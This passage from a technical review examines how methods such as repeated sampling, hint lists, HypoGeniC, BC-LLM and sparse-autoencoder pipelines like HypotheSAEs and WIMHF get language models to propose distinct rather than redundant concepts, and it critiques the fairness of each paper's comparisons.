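The last 16 answers added only 3.3 rules, or about one new rule for every five answers. These counts are approximate because a programming mistake can make two versions of one idea look different, and two different rules can agree on every input tested.

More distinct rules don't always mean more correct answers, either. With eight answers per problem, GPT-4o-mini produced 6.31 distinct rules on puzzles about small grids but solved only 5.4% of them. On problems about rewriting strings of text, it produced 2.51 distinct rules and solved 75.3%. Repeating a correct answer is harmless when a problem has only one. But a researcher who wants a list of concepts needs many correct answers, so repetition is a bigger problem there than in these puzzles.

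### Raising the temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The model chooses a word with score *s*ᵢ with a probability proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose two possible words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. The rarer word's probability rises to 25% at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 1% at 0.5. A higher temperature therefore makes rarer ideas more likely, but it also makes rarer words more likely in the middle of a sentence, and many of those are mistakes.

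Lee and colleagues kept the model and prompt fixed and tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2 on the number and grid puzzles. The number of distinct rules rose until a temperature of about 1.33, then levelled off. Accuracy stopped improving at 1.0. At 1.67 and 2.0, many answers contained no usable program, so the team limited the model to the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability. This removed the unusable answers, but the team suspects it also stopped diversity from rising further.

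Some of the earlier rise may come from programming mistakes rather than new ideas. If a model makes more mistakes at higher temperatures, the count of distinct programs goes up even when the ideas stay the same.

### Asking for a list first

When a language model answers the same prompt eight separate times, the answers are independent, so nothing steers the eighth away from repeating the first seven. When the model writes a single list instead, each item becomes part of the text it is continuing, and Lee and colleagues noticed that such lists seldom contain repeats. Their method, Mixture of Concepts, uses this in two steps.

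1. Ask the model for a list of short hints that might help, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting".
2. Send a separate prompt with each hint and collect one rule from each.

For preferences between chatbot answers, the hints might be tone, safety and formatting, and each would lead to a proposed concept.

The team compared this method with ordinary repeated sampling on four sets of problems. Both methods produced eight rules per problem with the same model at a temperature of 1. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using hints. The team set the temperature to 0 for the one-rule test.

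| Model | Distinct rules in 8, ordinary sampling | Distinct rules in 8, with hints | Accuracy change, 8 rules | Accuracy change, 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.21 | 4.58 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 4.71 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.58 | 5.58 | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.81 | 4.53 | +4.1 | +0.9 |

The hints increased the number of distinct rules for every model, but by at most one. Llama 3.1 gained the most but still produced more than two repeats in every eight rules, since different hints can lead to the same rule.

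The last column uses only one rule, so diversity can't matter, and it tests whether a hint simply helps the model reason. Three of the models gained little or nothing there. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement with eight rules comes from diversity. That seems right for those three models, but GPT-4o-mini gained almost as much with one rule as with eight.

These results also don't distinguish the effect of the list from that of the separate prompts that follow it. Asking for eight rules in one list would be simpler and might work just as well.

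The best number of hints is another open question. With 32 rules from GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 45.4% for ordinary sampling, 47.8% for 32 hints used once, 52.0% for 16 hints used twice and 48.9% for eight hints used four times. These figures measure only accuracy. Lee and colleagues recommend trying a hint twice partly because the second attempt may avoid a programming mistake, a benefit that would not apply to concepts proposed in plain language.

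All four models date from 2024, so the counts could be quite different for current ones.

### Feeding back wrong predictions

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes HypoGeniC, the method that produced one of the lists of restaurant concepts in earlier sections. HypoGeniC generates new ideas from the examples that its existing ideas don't explain.

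1. Show a language model a few labelled examples and ask for hypotheses. These form the bank.
2. For each new example, have the model predict the label with each of the highest-scoring hypotheses, and update their scores.
3. If enough of those hypotheses give the wrong label, set the example aside.
4. Once ten examples have accumulated, show them to the model and ask for new hypotheses. Keep the highest-scoring ones from the old and new sets together.

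After *t* examples, a hypothesis that the model has tested on *n* of them has the score

accuracy + α√(log *t* / *n*).

The second term favours hypotheses with few tests so far. With α at 0.5 and *t* at 100, a hypothesis that is right in 60% of 25 tests scores 0.815, slightly more than the 0.807 for one that is right in 70% of 100 tests.

Step 4 should encourage distinct ideas, because a paraphrase of a failed hypothesis will usually fail on the same examples. But each hypothesis is scored separately, so two wordings of the best one get nearly equal scores and can both stay in the bank. This may be why the same list includes two versions of wanting to return to a restaurant.

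Zhou and colleagues tested whether the updates helped by comparing the full procedure with the hypotheses from step 1 alone. They used 200 training examples and three models from 2023 or earlier (Claude 2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo). Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points at detecting fake hotel reviews, 8.1 at picking the more popular headline and 7.0 at picking the more popular tweet. Much of the gain on headlines and tweets came from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose first hypotheses were less accurate than chance. The other two models gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points on these tasks, and each accuracy, measured on 300 test examples, has a standard error of nearly three points.

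The comparison also favours the full procedure, HypoGeniC, because its reported result is the best across different settings and ways of combining hypotheses, while the version without updates used only its single best hypothesis. The team measured accuracy, not redundancy, so the results don't show whether the updates made the hypotheses more distinct.

Another of their results gives indirect evidence of overlap. They calculated how accurate the predictions would be if the model knew the answer to each example and could always choose the best hypothesis in the bank for it. The accuracy was 88.6% for hotel reviews, 84.1% for headlines and 88% for tweets, which they interpret as a sign of good hypotheses. But on a question with two possible answers, three independent hypotheses that are each right 60% of the time would include a correct one in 94% of cases, so the real hypotheses must often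 be wrong on the same examples. They may repeat one another, or the model that applies them may misread the same examples whichever hypothesis it uses.

Lee and colleagues tested feedback more fairly by giving each method the same number of attempts. They compared generating eight rules independently with generating four, then four revisions of the best one based on its errors. On the number puzzles, feedback raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 52% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 43% to 39%. This comparison also measured only accuracy.

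Another useful control is to remove the examples. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) runs HypoGeniC and two simpler methods with and without examples, again comparing accuracy. Counting the distinct hypotheses in both conditions would show whether different examples lead the model to different ideas or it mostly proposes what it would have proposed without them.

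### Replacing one concept at a time

A proposer can also see the concepts already on the list and suggest one to go with them. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, build a method called BC-LLM around this idea. It keeps a list of concepts, usually four to ten, and repeats these steps.

1. Drop one concept.
2. Find short phrases from the texts that help predict the target on top of the remaining concepts, using about half the data.
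3. Show a language model those phrases and the remaining concepts, and ask for ten candidates.
4. Annotate the candidates and pick one at random, favouring those that predict well.
5. Decide whether it should replace the dropped concept, using the other half of the data.

In the simplest version of step 5, the chance of accepting a candidate is

min(1, *L*_new / *L*_old),

where *L* is the probability that each version of the list gives to the outcomes in the second half of the data. Suppose "refuses the request" is on the list, the dropped concept was "uses headings", and the candidate is "declines to help". If headings raised the log of that probability by 10 and the paraphrase raises it by only 1, the chance of accepting the paraphrase is e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,000. But if the dropped concept was useless, the paraphrase will get in. A second noisy copy of a concept usually adds a little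 predictive value, so a list with more places than good ideas can still fill up with repeats.

The prompt in step 3 also tells the model not to propose any concept that it expects to agree or disagree with an existing one in more than 95% of cases. In the running example, "refuses the request" and "declines to help" agree on 95.2% of responses, so the rule would narrowly exclude the paraphrase. "Gives a short answer" would narrowly be allowed at 94.0%. "Complies in full" disagrees with "refuses the request" on 98% of responses, so it would also be excluded.

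The 95% agreement rule works less well for rare concepts. Two unrelated concepts that each apply to 2% of texts agree on about 96% of them, because neither applies to most texts. Taken literally, the rule would exclude nearly every pair of rare concepts. The model also has to estimate the agreement before anyone annotates the candidate, so the 95% threshold is only a rough guide.

Feng and colleagues compared BC-LLM with two other proposers that used the same language model. One suggested all its concepts at once, and the other added concepts based on examples that the current list predicted badly. In distinguishing related bird species in photographs, BC-LLM had an average accuracy of 68.0%, against 64.0% for the one-step proposer and 53.8% for the one that added concepts. The 95% intervals for BC-LLM and the one-step proposer overlap considerably.

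They also ran a test with known answers, in which five facts about a patient, such as smoking and unemployment, determined an invented outcome. BC-LLM recovered the true concepts better than the other methods. A proposed concept counted as a match if its annotations correlated with those of a true concept at more than 0.5 in either direction. The team checked by hand that the matching pairs were closely related, but 0.5 is a loose cutoff for treating two concepts as the same, since refusals and short answers, with a correlation of 0.82, would easily count as a match.

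They reported both precision, the share of proposed concepts that match a true one, and recall, the share of true concepts found. The difference matters for redundancy because six wordings of "the patient smokes" would have 100% precision but only 20% recall.

Neither accuracy nor recovery measures duplication, and duplicates would be hard to count fairly across BC-LLM's full output. The method produces many versions of the list, which may word the same idea differently. In a hospital dataset, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the versions and "substance dependence" in 6%. The researchers consider such variation desirable when the data can't distinguish between the wordings. Duplicates should be counted within each list, because pooling all the versions would make the method look very redundant even if no single list contained duplicates.

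Some newer systems show the model earlier proposals without dropping any. The prompt in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) includes prior knowledge that the model should not test again and a list of earlier hypotheses to avoid, so novelty and low redundancy are separate requests. Such a list is easy to add, but the only way to find out how well it works is to compare the same prompt with and without it.

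### Combining literature with data

Published research is another source of different ideas. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave one proposer summaries of up to ten papers, while HypoGeniC worked from labelled examples. They ran the models at near-zero temperature, so any variety had to come from their inputs.

They then combined the two banks. A language model first checked every pair of hypotheses within each bank and marked the pair redundant if either hypothesis implied the other. A program then filtered each bank in order of accuracy on the training data, so if a bank contained both a broad hypothesis and its subtype, the more accurate one stayed. The final list of 20 included up to ten of the best hypotheses from the data, and the remaining places were filled at random from the literature.

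The procedure does not check for duplicates between the two banks, where a repeat would be most likely to survive. In one example the team gives, the model proposed from the literature that truthful hotel reviews "often provide a balanced perspective", and from the data that reviews mentioning both good and bad aspects of a stay are more likely to be truthful. Both could end up on the final list.

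To see how much the banks differed, the researchers showed people 50 pairs of hypotheses, one from each bank, and asked whether the second added something meaningfully new. The majority said yes for 84% of pairs about fake reviews and 80% of pairs about detecting AI-written stories. The researchers conclude that the two sources complement each other.

These percentages may make the banks look more different than they are. Suppose each bank has ten hypotheses, which makes 100 possible pairs, and 16 of those pairs are redundant. If the redundant pairs are spread at random, only about 17% of the hypotheses in one bank have no counterpart in the other. If the 16 pairs come from four hypotheses in each bank that all express one idea, 60% have no counterpart. It would be more useful to measure how many hypotheses in each bank match at least one in the other.

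The main results again concern accuracy, this time on data from different sources than the training examples. The researchers report an average gain of 3.37 points over HypoGeniC alone, but that figure uses the best of three ways of combining the sources for each task. Simply joining HypoGeniC's bank to the literature bank for every task gives an average gain of 1.9 points. All the methods were limited to 20 hypotheses, so a longer list can't explain the difference, but better hypotheses could, rather than less repetition.

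### Recovering hypotheses that are known to be true

If researchers build a dataset around known hypotheses, they can count how many a proposer finds. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four models with six methods on 194 datasets, some real and some artificial. On harder artificial tasks, the best combinations of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the true hypotheses.

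Like one-to-one matching, recovery penalises redundancy, but a low score may have other causes. If there are ten true hypotheses and a list of 20 proposals recovers four of them, the other 16 could be paraphrases of those four or 16 different wrong ideas. Better prompting for diversity might help in the first case, but in the second the proposals are already varied and the proposer needs better evidence. Reporting the number of distinct proposals alongside the recovery rate would distinguish the two cases.

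It is also hard to decide whether a planted hypothesis has been recovered. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which describes a similar test, points out that a proposal can involve the right variables but get the direction or conditions wrong, and that a proposal can be true without being one of the planted hypotheses. A simple count of matches would treat a useful discovery of this second kind as a failure.

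### Other explanations for a difference between prompts

A prompt can look better at producing distinct concepts for reasons other than its wording, such as the number of proposals sampled. In the number puzzles, with the same model and prompt, 37% of GPT-4o-mini's rules were distinct in samples of eight, but only 25% in samples of 32. A study that took eight proposals from one prompt and 32 from another could therefore find a difference even if the prompts were identical.

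The number of candidates each method can choose from also matters. In the test with patient notes, BC-LLM made five passes over a list of six concepts and asked for ten candidates for each concept on each pass, about 300 in total. The rival method that added concepts ran for ten rounds and added at most one per round. Some of BC-LLM's advantage may come from having more candidates, and some from being able to remove earlier choices.

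The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. With ordinary sampling, Llama 3.1 produced 4.58 distinct rules out of eight, the same number as GPT-4o-mini produced with hints. Comparing only these two results would suggest that the hints made no difference. The ranking of methods can also depend on the model. On the bird photographs, the one-step proposer scored higher than the one that added concepts when both used GPT-4o-mini (64.0% against 53.8%), but lower when both used Claude 3.5 Haiku (58.3% against 64.0%).

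Many systems filter out duplicates before anyone sees the proposals, and this is the easiest of these problems to overlook. In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), a separate agent compares each new hypothesis with the existing ones and turns repeats into updates. If a new hypothesis predicts the opposite of an existing one for the same mechanism, the agent records it as evidence against the existing one. The resulting list should contain few duplicates, but that doesn't show that the prompt elicited distinct hypotheses.

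Suppose one prompt produces 40 proposals and another produces 20, and each list contains 15 distinct concepts. A filter that removes every duplicate reduces both lists to 15, so the prompts look equally good even though the first needed twice as many proposals. If a researcher filters only the first list, the first prompt looks better even though it produced more duplicates. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the filter, a researcher can run both prompts on the same model and texts, request the same number of proposals, and count the distinct ones before and after applying the same filter.

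## Eliciting concepts through learned features

Even with a good prompt, a language model that proposes concepts directly also selects which ideas to mention, and it tends to repeat the same ones. A proposer can avoid this by using an autoencoder or a similar numerical method to find a way in which the texts vary, so that the language model only has to describe it. Most published comparisons favour sparse autoencoders, but few of them measure repetition directly, and the people who designed a method usually ran its tests.

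### Breadth counts for four proposers

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods, taking 20 concepts from each method on three datasets. The table gives the breadth counts (the number of concepts that are significant in a joint regression).

| Method | What the language model describes | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost and time, speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
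| HypotheSAEs | SAE features that predict the target | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | Units of a network trained on the target | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92, 905 minutes |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | Labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02, 575 minutes |

Only HypoGeniC, which prompts for new ideas when its old ones predict badly, relies on prompting alone. NLParam and BERTopic also give the language model something learned from the data, but they barely outperform HypoGeniC, so using learned features does not by itself explain the 45.

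Movva and colleagues argue that learning features without the target lets their SAE explore a wider range of concepts. That may explain the gap with NLParam, but BERTopic also forms its clusters without the target. BERTopic probably struggles on the headlines because it sorts texts by subject, and the headlines in each pair were written for the same article, so they differ mainly in wording. An SAE can give one headline several features at once, such as one for mentioning a video and another for asking a question.

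The methods also had different amounts of data. HypotheSAEs needs few annotations during training, so it could use all 114,000 training speeches and 200,000 reviews. NLParam and HypoGeniC annotate every training text. Movva and colleagues allowed them up to about 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs, enough for 20,000 texts. The original experiments used far fewer, with 4,748 texts for NLParam and 200 for HypoGeniC. Training size can't explain the result on headlines, where HypotheSAEs had its largest lead, because every method could use all 8,800 training pairs.

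Two other differences favour HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC proposed concepts with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o. Movva and colleagues tuned the size of their SAE for each dataset, from 288 features for headlines to 4,096 for speeches, but ran NLParam and HypoGeniC with default settings. A test by an outside team that tuned every method equally and used the same proposer model for all of them would be more convincing.

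Breadth counts are also an imperfect measure of distinctness, because noisy copies of one concept can all be significant. On the restaurant reviews, six of HypotheSAEs's 15 significant concepts are complaints about staff or service, and counting them as one leaves at most ten. Merging repeats in the same way leaves 11 for BERTopic, 10 for NLParam and 8 for HypoGeniC, so HypotheSAEs no longer leads. This merging is strict, since rudeness and slow service aren't quite the same complaint. HypotheSAEs's lead on the headlines holds up better. Merging its two concepts about surprise, its two about a male or female subject, and its three about images, video and looking still leaves 11, against five for NLParam.

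Tests with known topics avoid this problem, because copies of one concept can't match several topics. When recovering 15 Wikipedia topics, HypotheSAEs had a mean F1 of 0.47, BERTopic 0.40, NLParam 0.16 and HypoGeniC 0.12. The SAE method again scored highest, but BERTopic, the cheapest method, now came second. BERTopic was designed to sort articles into subjects, so this test probably suits it better than the headlines did.

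The length of the list also affects the comparison. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 concepts instead of 20 on the speeches, the number of significant concepts rose from 15 to 33, but their share fell from 75% to 33%.

### What a description preserves

A learned feature settles what the language model has to describe, but a bad description can still lose the finding. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let *Z* be 1 when the feature is active on a text, and let *Ẑ* be 1 when the text fits the description. The separation *S* is the difference in the average target between texts with a 1 and texts with a 0, ignoring the sign. If the target lies between 0 and 1, then

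|*S*(*Ẑ*) − *S*(*Z*)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[*Ẑ* = 0], Pr[*Z* = 0]).

Precision and recall here compare the texts that fit the description with those on which the feature is active.

Suppose the feature is active on 10% of texts, the description fits 10%, and precision and recall are both 0.95. The right-hand side is then 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056, so if the feature's separation is 0.15, its description's must be at least 0.09. With precision and recall of 0.80, the right-hand side rises to 0.22, which exceeds the separation of all but one headline concept. The result explains why accurate descriptions matter, but it guarantees little for descriptions of ordinary quality. The result also treats each feature separately, so two accurate descriptions can still be near-copies.

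The test with ten GPT-4o descriptions of each restaurant-review feature gives a better idea of the usual loss. Across 20 features, the best-matching descriptions together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst-matching ones explained 61%. For the feature with one description about billing and another about responding to a complaint, the billing description explained 10% of the variation and the other explained almost none.

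A breadth count therefore also depends on how well the language model writes descriptions. One attempt per feature may be enough. On the speeches, a version of HypotheSAEs that wrote a single description per feature and skipped the check produced 14 significant concepts, compared with 15 for the full version. It cost $0.15, slightly less than BERTopic, which produced 10.

### WIMHF against Inverse Constitutional AI

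Comparing WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI more directly contrasts learned features with prompting. The table shows how many concepts Movva and colleagues found significant in each dataset, using the ten strongest concepts from each method and controlling for length. "Separate" means one regression per method, and "joint" means one regression with all 20 concepts.

| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | WIMHF, joint | Inverse Constitutional AI, separate | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint |
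|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Total of 50 | 43 | 34 | 28 | 21 |

WIMHF has the higher total, but the results vary a lot by dataset. On Community Alignment, four of Inverse Constitutional AI's five significant concepts stop being significant once WIMHF's are added to the regression. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, half of WIMHF's eight significant concepts stop being significant when the two sets are combined, while all of Inverse Constitutional AI's remain significant. A test on PKU-SafeRLHF alone would have favored Inverse Constitutional AI, the prompting method.

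The two methods also fill in their columns differently. An annotator judges which answer better fits each of Inverse Constitutional AI's concepts, so those columns contain annotator error. WIMHF's columns appear to hold the SAE's own values, as they do in its main analysis. These values are finer than the annotator's three labels and don't depend on whether a description is accurate, so some of WIMHF's lead may come from better measurement. Having the same annotator label both lists would remove that advantage.

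Reading the concepts is at least as informative as counting them. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preferences for unsafe answers and Markdown formatting on LMArena, and the dislike of luxury recommendations on Community Alignment. Its significant concepts, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", tended to be broader than WIMHF's.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that counting significant concepts isn't the only way to judge such methods, since the aim is to find something people can act on. They suggest the two methods can be complementary, because concepts from both remain significant in a shared regression. The difference between broad and narrow concepts is better evidence for this than the regression, where imperfect copies of the same concept could also remain significant. A researcher who can run both methods has a good reason to do so and merge the lists.

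### Describable features and distinct ones

To find out what the SAE contributes, Movva and colleagues replaced it with two simpler sources of features and left the rest of WIMHF unchanged. One was the 32 numbers in the embedding difference that vary most. The other was the first 32 principal components, which are uncorrelated directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. The table gives averages over seven datasets. A feature counts as high-fidelity if its description's fidelity is statistically significant, and as non-redundant if the description also differs in meaning from the others.

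| Source of 32 features | Mean fidelity | High-fidelity | Also non-redundant | Non-redundant share of high-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 92% |
| Top embedding dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 84% |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 94% |

The SAE yields nearly four times as many distinct concepts as the principal components because it has four times as many features that a language model can describe. The last column shows that a slightly smaller share of the SAE's describable features are distinct. The SAE also yields 1.68 times as many distinct concepts as the embedding dimensions. It has 1.54 times as many describable features, and the share of them that are distinct is only 1.09 times as high.

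The shares slightly disadvantage the SAE because a longer list contains more pairs of descriptions that could be redundant. The SAE's 19.6 descriptions form about 182 pairs, compared with about 74 for the 12.7 from embedding dimensions and about 10 for the 4.9 from principal components. Dividing the number of rejected descriptions by the number of pairs gives roughly 0.9% for the SAE, 2.7% for the embedding dimensions and 3% for the principal components. The 3% figure is very rough, since it depends on a third of a feature per dataset. With lists of equal length, the SAE might well produce fewer redundant descriptions, but most of its lead would still come from features that are easier to describe.

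A description can also be labeled "high-fidelity" on the basis of a weak correlation. With 300 annotated pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is statistically significant, so a description can pass the test and still miss most of what activates the feature.

The test may also have been harder for the principal components. WIMHF draws the 300 pairs from those on which a feature isn't zero. An SAE feature is zero on most pairs, so the pairs where it isn't zero usually involve the concept. A principal component is almost never zero, so its sample includes many pairs with small, ambiguous values.

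A similar comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues suggests this isn't the main reason for the gap. They checked descriptions only on pairs with large values, which removes most of the disadvantage. Principal components still gave just four describable features out of 32. Their data were 27,734 pairs of answers judged by three language models. The ranges in the table show how the count varied with which judge's preferences the method used, and the AUC is for predicting GPT-5.1's choices.

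| Source of 32 features | Reliably described | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63 |
| SAE with 32 features | 18 | 0.61 |
| The 32 most predictive features from an SAE with 128 | 7–17 | 0.63 |
| Principal components of a network trained on the choices | 0–4 | 0.81 |
| SAE on the same network | 4–6 | 0.81 |

The first two counts are close to WIMHF's 4.9 and 19.6. This is useful confirmation from a different team, although that team copied WIMHF's SAE design and its three data sources were all among WIMHF's seven.

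Features from the trained network predict far better, but a language model can rarely describe them. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. Wedgwood and colleagues describe one split of the data for training the network and another for testing the predictions, but do not say whether the two splits are the same. If they differ, the test includes examples that the network was trained on. The network also receives the user's prompt, which the other methods do not.

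Choosing the most predictive features from a larger SAE raised AUC by only about 0.02 and reduced the number of describable features. The reduction may come from the selection method, in which case HypotheSAEs could have the same problem, since it selects features in much the same way. It could also come from the larger SAE, since a smaller share of features tends to be usable as an SAE grows.

None of these counts measures redundancy. Two of the 18 describable features, both about fulfilling harmful or sensitive requests, look like one idea in different words, so 18 is best read as an upper limit on the number of distinct concepts.

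### Larger autoencoders

WIMHF's SAE has 32 features by default, while the SAEs that researchers use to study the inside of language models can have millions. Movva and colleagues tried sizes from 16 to 128. Across the seven datasets, the average share of features that were both high-fidelity and non-redundant fell from 39.3% with 32 features to 29.2% with 128. The average number of such features rose from about 13 to 37, and on Community Alignment the number rose from 24 to 72.

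The larger SAEs didn't predict people's choices any better. Movva and colleagues take this as confirmation that the extra features are largely redundant, but a distinct feature can also be unrelated to what people prefer. On Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 features added 48 usable ones by the team's own measure. Although 32 features are enough to explain the choices, a researcher who wants to know how the answers differ might reasonably prefer 128 and remove the repeats afterwards.

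The unexplained gap between this 39.3% and the ablation's 56% is 5.4 features out of 32. If both experiments started with the same 19.6 high-fidelity features, the size test rejected 7.0 as repeats and the ablation only 1.6, perhaps because the size test used a stricter cut-off. The size test may instead have started with fewer high-fidelity features, for example because it used different descriptions.

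The difference affects how repetitive an SAE seems. Under the first explanation, only 64% of the describable features were distinct in the size test, compared with 92% in the ablation. Comparisons within each experiment are still informative if each used one rule throughout, but neither percentage reliably estimates how often SAE concepts repeat.

### Naming a theme, removing it and searching again

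HARP, the search agent in *Retrieval is Enough*, tries to avoid repeating concepts while it searches for them. It trains no features. Given a vector from inside a language model, averaged over a passage, it must name five concepts in the passage without seeing the text. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, runs the search.

1. Search a database of 26 million vectors, each stored with the words around it, for the ones nearest to the passage's vector.
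2. Name a theme that several of the retrieved snippets share, such as music.
3. Average the vectors of those snippets, subtract the average of some snippets without the theme, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
4. Remove that direction from the passage's vector *a*:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*.

5. Search again with *a*′. If music still dominates the results, build a better direction or remove several directions at once. Otherwise keep the theme and look for the next one.

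In later rounds, the agent removes all the accepted themes from the original vector together.

Suppose the vector *a* = 3*u* + 2*v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions for two themes, music and radio charts. The first search mostly returns snippets about music. Removing the *u* component leaves 2*v*, so the next search should return snippets about charts. A language model told to "name another theme" can still repeat the first one, but here the vector no longer contains the evidence for that theme.

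But removing one theme also weakens any other that points in a similar direction. If *u* and *v* have a cosine of 0.8, removing *u* leaves only 60% of *v*'s length. In the running example, a direction built from refusals would probably also contain brevity, because nearly all the refusals are short. Removing it could hide the separate idea "gives a short answer". The loop can therefore treat two different ideas as repeats because they happen to occur together in the data, much as the phi coefficient does.

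The experiment used 200 bill summaries and 200 Wikipedia passages to compare HARP with an SAE of about 131,000 features and with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about vectors inserted into it. HARP's judge scored average redundancy at about 0.10 or lower for both HARP and the SAE, which is at most about two repeats in every five lists. The oracle averaged 0.24 on the bills and 0.31 on Wikipedia, or roughly one repeat per list.

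Both HARP and the oracle had instructions to return distinct concepts, so the instruction alone doesn't explain HARP's lower rate. The projection step is a plausible reason, but HARP's agent can also take up to 25 steps and sees the themes it has already accepted, while the oracle is a smaller model that answers a single question. Running HARP without the projection (step 4) would show how much it contributes.

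The SAE's low rate is also hard to attribute to its features. The pipeline ranks the active features, giving more weight to rare ones, and looks up an existing description of each. GPT-5-nano then uses these descriptions to write the final five concepts, and may merge duplicates as it does. Counting repeats among the descriptions before that step would test the SAE more fairly.

A list with few repeats can also be poor. HARP's concepts covered the passages about 1.9 times as well as the SAE's and 1.6 times as well as the oracle's, so the oracle's concepts covered more than the SAE's despite more frequent repeats. *Retrieval is Enough* describes many of the SAE's concepts as generic, and five different generic concepts can provide little information about a particular bill. HARP also had some help on the bills, because its designers added legal texts to its database when it had too few to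 identify the bills' subjects. Adding them required no retraining.
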